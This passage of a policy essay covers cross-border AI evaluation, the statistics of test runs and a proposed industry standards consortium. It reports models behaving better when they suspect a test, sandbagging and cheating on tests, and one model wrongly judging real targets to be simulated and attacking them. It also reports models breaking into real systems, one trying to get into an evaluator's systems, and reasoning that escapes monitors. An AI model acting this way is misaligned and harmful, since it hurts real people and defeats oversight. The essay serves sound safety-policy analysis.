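Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it treats as likely tests, but misbehaves in 5 per cent of other tasks. If it treats 96 per cent of laboratory runs as likely tests, the laboratory will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent of runs. If it treats 10 per cent of real tasks as likely tests, it will misbehave in 4.5 per cent of all real tasks, more than twenty times the laboratory rate. A foreign government that accepted the laboratory's figure would badly underestimate misbehaviour in real use, even though the laboratory had measured it correctly.

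In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) distinguishes between a model considering that it is being tested, believing it, and changing its behaviour as a result. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. But cheema found little in Anthropic's published assessment about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

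Some evidence comes from Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), describes giving it a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it guess. Still, the drop is too large to assume that the effect is small.

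A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026, UK AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation, so a failed test remains informative even though passes have become harder to interpret.

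More realistic tests help. UK AISI reports that models considered the possibility of a test much less often in its simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company than in the tool the simulation was based on. But models are improving too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

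### How many clean runs are enough?

Even a model that never noticed it was being tested would be hard to certify as safe, because serious failures may be rare. If a model fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the largest *p* still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

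| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 1.9% | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row shows the number of tasks used to test each model in each language in the joint exercise. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

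Several things can raise the number of runs needed. Repeating a task adds little if the model usually responds in the same way. Ten attempts at each of 79 tasks, all without a failure, make 790 runs and would rule out failure rates above 0.4 per cent, but if all ten attempts at each task had the same outcome, they would count as only 79 runs and the limit would be 3.8 per cent. Few laboratories can pay people to read 30,000 long transcripts, so AI judges would do most of the reading. If the judges missed one failure in three, the laboratory would need 45,000 runs. If the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of runs, only 1,200 of the 30,000 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and those would only rule out failure rates above 1 in 400.

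The limit also applies only to the kinds of task that the laboratory sampled. Ninety measurements can be enough for a phone because its power changes smoothly with frequency and temperature, so engineers can infer the values between measurements. But Seah and colleagues found that agents sometimes carried out one harmful task and refused a similar one, with no clear reason for the difference. Random sampling is even less useful for predicting whether an attacker will succeed, because an attacker will search for wording that works.

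### What governments could accept soon

Certifying that a model is safe would therefore go beyond what any laboratory can currently show. It would also require governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and they may weigh the same model's benefits and dangers differently. A narrower statement is easier to accept, such as that a named version of a model, with certain tools and settings, solved 31 of 40 hacking puzzles. Each government could then decide how to respond to that result.

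Such a statement needs a common protocol and a common report format. Network members have agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and give the uncertainty of their results, but not on how flexible a report template should be. They completed their first guidance for outside evaluators for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, and it covers settings, scoring and record-keeping, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The American standards agency, NIST (2026), described the earlier consensus as preliminary and said its AI centre would keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

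Governments could also recognise each other's laboratories, as they do for phones, but each laboratory would have to show that it can contain the models it tests. Four times, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In another incident, UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. UK AISI afterwards paused its most dangerous hacking tests, then tightened internet controls and began to monitor runs as they happened, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An accreditation scheme could require every laboratory to take these precautions.

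Tests for dangerous capabilities produce the results best suited to sharing between countries. A model that breaks into a test network once is capable of doing so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested, and a second laboratory can try to reproduce the attack. By the time Britain published its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it had tested leading models for two years in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

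A low score is weaker evidence, because the laboratory may have given the model poor tools or the model may have deliberately underperformed. High scores need checking too, since models sometimes cheat. UK AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up error, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

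Some governments have begun to cooperate in pairs. According to UK AISI, the British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Sharing findings is useful, but it falls short of accepting another country's results in place of one's own tests.

### Access to models and test questions

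A laboratory that tests phones can buy its own sample in a shop, but one that tests AI models usually sends questions to a model on the developer's computers and has to trust that the developer has not changed it. The laboratory would learn more if it had the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. For instance, Anthropic's finding about the 43 per cent of transcripts depended on looking inside the model, so an outsider who can only send questions could not check it.

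Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so sending them to ten countries would create ten more places to steal them from. Foreign evaluators could instead work at the developer's site or in a secure facility that both governments trust. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use, if they had access to the computers running it.

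3GPP can publish its test cases without making the results less reliable, because a phone designed to pass the power test has the right power. But if an AI model has seen the answers to a biology test, its score is misleading. Publishing questions about pathogens or unpatched software could also help attackers. Canada's institute therefore recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withholding sensitive biological and cyber data and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards.

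Under that approach, one government would accept the result of a test whose questions it had not read. Close allies might let each other's cleared staff inspect the questions, but rivals are unlikely to, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains information about building one.

### Updates and audits

Test results also go out of date quickly. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic moved to Mythos 5.2 in November. Findings about one version may not hold for the next. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview, when given sabotage already under way, continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. Similarly, peralice reported that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious, then found four days later that Fable 5.2 mostly stopped.

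An agreement on mutual recognition would need rules about which changes void a result. A new model would need the full set of tests. A new tool or a relaxed safeguard would also call for retesting, because giving a model internet access, for example, can make it more dangerous without altering its weights, but it might need only the tests it could affect. Results could also expire after a few months, since users find new ways to get more out of an old model.

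Governments could also audit the developer, as the NESAS scheme does with makers of network equipment. An auditor would look at how the company tests its models, who can delay a release, and what happened after past incidents. These procedures change more slowly than models do, and an auditor can examine many of them without seeing weights or dangerous test questions. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes process standards, such as those for incident response plans, as the best fit for cooperation between the United States and China, and would leave product tests and safety thresholds to countries with similar values.

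Early reviews of developers have been limited. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent evaluation group, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the researchers expect different terms in future. But a foreign government would have little reason to rely on an audit that the audited company could suppress. As with network equipment, even an auditor with full access could vouch for the developer's methods but not for the model.

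### Would governments keep to it?

Accepting test results across borders gives companies that want to sell their models abroad a reason to cooperate, because one set of tests would give them access to several markets. If a government withdrew, its developers could have to repeat tests in other countries. The phone market has similar incentives, but they don't apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research, which may be its most capable.

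Cheating by a testing laboratory would be hard to detect from outside. A government might press its institute to test a national champion's model leniently, and a lenient report looks much like an honest report on a harmless model. Other members could retest a random sample of models. This would expose false results fairly well on a fixed set of hacking puzzles, but less well on judgments about a model's behaviour, where honest reviewers already disagree.

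The Network took 20 months from its founding to complete its first guidance. That is fast compared with radio treaties but slow for AI, so members would have to let technical staff update the tests without a new agreement each time.

The United States and China could avoid most of these difficulties by running a joint trial on a model that anyone can download. Both governments could use the same test protocol and compare results without exchanging model weights. They could also share the questions for harmless tasks.

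## Could rival AI developers write common safety standards?

An auditor needs written requirements to check an AI developer against. Rival phone makers wrote theirs together in 3GPP, but rival AI developers have no similar organisation. Other bodies have started work on AI standards. At a 2025 session summarised in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, described standards as the top priority for global cooperation on AI, ahead of safety.

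### What exists so far

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Each member country has one vote. Fort counted 39 participating and 26 observing countries in August 2024, when the committee had published 31 standards. Most of these defined terms or gave general guidance, and few dealt with the most capable models. One of the standards, ISO/IEC 42001, lets an outside auditor certify how a company manages its AI work, but not whether any model is safe. China takes part in SC 42 and hosted its first meeting in 2018.

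In the European Union, regulators presume that a company complies with part of the AI Act if it follows the matching "harmonised" standard, which the European Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested these standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A post by adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements that no international standard yet covered.

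In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. Only one was out by late October. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027. AI built into products with their own safety rules has until August 2028.

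The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It relies on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Kroet (2025) reports that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

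The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage systemic risks, and the code divides that work into four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning each risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and checking that the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist.

ETSI, the European body in 3GPP, has written a standard for protecting AI systems from attack, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles for five stages of a system's life, from design to retirement. *A world first* (2026) describes how ETSI drew on British government guidance and consulted standards bodies in more than 30 European countries. Huawei and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre were founding members of the ETSI group that began this work in 2019. Less than a year later, Britain ordered operators to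 remove Huawei's 5G equipment.

Developers also write their own safety frameworks. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish documents stating which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

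The latest joint pledge is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reports that six countries and ten companies agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. The companies also promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, from Anadolu Ajansı, lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed.

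### Which countries should take part?

Fort proposes three ways for government AI safety institutes to help write standards, and rates each one.

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low |

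The Seoul signatories are the EU and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, that promised in 2024 to cooperate on AI safety. They have similar values, so they could agree on safety thresholds and revise them often. Other countries might copy their standards or reject them as a rich countries' project. Most of the signatories' AI safety institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. The case for this group has weakened since Fort wrote, because the American institute was the only member to miss the Network's largest joint exercise.

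A process with the United States and China would include the governments whose companies lead in AI. Fort thinks it could reduce dangerous competition between them, with other countries mediating, though China may prefer to talk to the United States alone. American suspicion of China's conduct in standards bodies is the main obstacle. China had no AI safety institute in 2024, so Fort suggested CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as counterparts. The process could start in the dialogue that began in September 2026.

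Working through SC 42 would require the fewest new institutions and procedures, and would include countries such as Brazil, India and Rwanda. But national delegations often lack deep knowledge of AI and depend on companies for it. Fort wants the institutes to advise them, so that someone with technical knowledge represents the public. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, which is too slow for frontier models.

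These routes are compatible. A small group could write a standard quickly and submit it to SC 42 after gaining some experience using it.

### A 3GPP for AI safety

The main developers could set up a consortium. Companies would join through a national standards body or safety institute, as they join 3GPP through a regional partner. An American and a Chinese company could then both belong without a treaty between their governments. Cloud companies, insurers, independent evaluators and large customers such as banks and hospitals would also be members.

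The few companies that train frontier models could easily dominate a standards consortium. To prevent this, the consortium could copy the Global Certification Forum and require two majorities in votes, one among developers and one among all other members. Banks and hospitals that rely on AI agents have as much reason to demand thorough tests as mobile network operators did.

Members would propose ideas in writing, with evidence such as results from trying a monitoring method on a model that anyone can download. The consortium would publish these proposals so that outsiders could follow the argument and most of the work would stay within the American export exemption for published standards. The documents would have to omit details that would help an attacker.

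Governments would set the requirements, and engineers would work out how to meet them.

| What governments would require | What engineers would specify |
|---|---|
| Thieves can't easily copy a model | Encryption, who has access, and limits on outgoing data |
| The developer can stop an agent that is out of control | The longest acceptable delay, and how often to rehearse |
| Regulators hear quickly about serious incidents | Levels of severity, deadlines and a common form |
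| Named people answer for each risk | Their duties, staff and access to information |

An engineering limit can give a security team time to notice a theft. If a model's files fill one terabyte and the computers that hold them can send out only 100 kilobytes a second beyond their normal traffic, a thief needs 10 million seconds, or almost four months, to copy them all.

The EU code already sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. A common reporting form would let a Japanese regulator understand a report written for the EU.

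Governments would still disagree about what counts as unsafe. China's rules for chatbots, for example, prohibit content that threatens the state's power. 3GPP includes a region's legal requirements in its standards as options, and doing the same for AI would let China keep such a rule without imposing it on anyone else.

The consortium could publish a release every six months, freeze each text, and set a date on which it expires.

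### What would make companies comply?

An AI model without safeguards still works, unlike a phone that can't connect, so something else would have to make the standard worth following.

Access to a large market has the best record so far of getting rival AI developers to accept common standards. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission began to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For companies that sign the EU's code of practice, the Commission focuses on whether they keep to it, which makes enforcement more predictable. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Most leading American developers signed, even though the US government accused the Commission of forcing them to.

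But a company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some Llama models in 2024. Enforcement also depends heavily on what developers report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' test results and figures on computing power. The Commission has at least begun to seek more detail. In November it requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices.

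Governments are also large customers. American agencies generally require cloud services to pass a security scheme called FedRAMP, and many companies go through it to win federal business. Governments can set conditions on how a model behaves too, though these may have little to do with safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's tests of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

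Courts can hold a company liable for ignoring an available precaution. In 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a storm that the crews could have avoided if they had had working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners had fitted radios by then, but in 1932 an appeals court still held the owners of these two liable. A published AI standard would make it easier to show what a careful developer should have done. Under a new EU liability law, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, courts will presume that a product is defective if it broke a relevant mandatory safety rule. But lawsuits come after the harm, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

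Insurers have sometimes created the standard themselves. In 1894 American fire insurers backed an electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers are more hesitant about AI. In late 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. That suggests they can't yet price the risk, and a standard with good incident data would help them price it.

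Suppliers can enforce rules through contracts. In 2006 five competing card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a joint council to maintain a security standard for card data. Shops that break it risk penalties and can eventually lose the right to accept cards. Cloud companies could likewise refuse to rent large clusters to developers that ignore a safety standard. This would be difficult because Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out much of the computing power and also own stakes in leading developers, and Google trains frontier models itself. Chipmakers that want to sell more chips also have little reason to turn customers away.

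The need for interoperability could push AI developers towards common standards, as it did in mobile, when their agents have to connect to other people's systems. For example, a bank could refuse any agent that doesn't identify its operator and obey a standard command to stop, so a developer that left those features out would lose business. This would work for agents that make payments or bookings, but it wouldn't affect a model used only inside its developer's own data centre.

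### Sharing safety methods

Patent pools and FRAND promises are of little use in AI safety, because companies usually publish a method or keep it secret and seldom patent it. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human judgments, and developers across the industry have since used versions of it. Companies disclose less about the filters that block dangerous requests, partly because an attacker could use the details.

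Instead of a pool, consortium members could promise to disclose any method that the standard requires and let everyone use it for free. There is some precedent in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, which announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A company has some reason to share its safety methods, because a rival's disaster could bring strict regulation for everyone. But it also has a reason to withhold them if customers choose its models for their safety.

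Competition law is a further obstacle, since developers that agree on what to build or when to release it may be breaking the law. A 2004 American statute limits the damages a standards organisation can face but doesn't protect the companies that take part. An exemption for AI safety work would help, but it would have to be narrow.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it revealed the arrangement. The companies had met legitimately to develop technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, but then agreed not to compete by cleaning it more thoroughly than the law required. An exemption for AI developers should therefore let them share methods and agree on a minimum standard, but keep it illegal for them to promise not to exceed it.

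### Keeping up with the models

Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months. The table shows roughly how many models would appear while each process ran once.

| Process | Time | New models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's usual interval between revisions | 5 years | 15 |
| World Radiocommunication Conference cycle | 4 years | 12 |
| First harmonised standard for the AI Act | 41 months | 10 |
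| Typical new ISO standard | 3 years | 9 |
| 3GPP release | 18 to 24 months | 4 to 6 |
| Drafting of the EU code of practice | About 9 months | 2 |
| Proposed consortium release | 6 months | 1 |

A six-month cycle is ambitious but plausible. 3GPP must give chip designers time to build hardware, whereas an AI developer can change much of its software and many of its procedures within weeks. The EU code shows that experts can write a fairly detailed text in under a year when a law sets a deadline. Principles about who is responsible for a risk could stay the same for years, so each release would mainly update tests and technical limits.

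### Would the leading companies write rules for themselves?

Rival developers would certainly try, because they employ most of the people who know how frontier models work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. According to the AI Standards Hub, until drafts came out for public comment, outsiders needed access to committee meetings or fragments of their minutes to get a clear picture of the work. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog, has asked the European Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

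Publishing documents, requiring two majorities and funding places for independent experts would reduce this influence but not remove it, because a developer could still choose which experimental results to show the others.

Another objection is that companies will agree only on rules that the least careful of them already follows. Stanciuc (2026) reports a related complaint in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*: the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. A low minimum still helps if it makes the worst developers improve, and governments can demand more. But it could hurt if politicians treated it as a substitute for law. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which safety institutes audit models, security and company management, and can halt development if the risk is unacceptable, which is a power no industry consortium could give itself.

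Engineers might also standardise a method too early. Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the better ways to catch misbehaviour, but a standard that depended on it would become less effective over time, because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. The usual remedy is to specify the result and let developers choose the method. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would require the developer to prove that its model is safe, using whatever evidence it has. Another starts with evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon with a model's help, and works backwards to practical tests. For many dangers, though, nobody can yet measure the result reliably, so the consortium would have to specify some methods and replace them often.

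### Where to start

Of the five conditions for a durable agreement, a consortium would come closest to meeting the one on revision. It would do worst at discouraging members from leaving, which would depend almost entirely on pressure from regulators, customers and insurers. That pressure would affect a developer that sells worldwide but not a military laboratory.

Whether the other conditions are met depends on what a standard covers. An auditor can time a shutdown drill, or count the days a company took to report an incident, without seeing a model's weights. Without an audit, outsiders cannot tell whether a company holds its drills, so somebody has to carry one out. There is no agreed measure of whether a model's goals are safe, and checking would require much deeper access. These differences favour starting with standards for shutdown, incident reporting and lines of responsibility.

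Auditors can also measure how well a developer protects its models from theft, but an audit would reveal the developer's weak points, so each country would probably insist on using its own auditors. The US and Chinese governments might hesitate to help each other's companies keep out spies, but both would benefit if criminals and terrorists found it harder to steal a model.

Several governments are looking for a forum. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Canada is campaigning for a global AI safety board, which its AI minister says must be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Neither plan has American support so far. A consortium of companies would not have to wait for that support, but Washington would need to confirm early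 on that American engineers may attend meetings with Zhipu's engineers.
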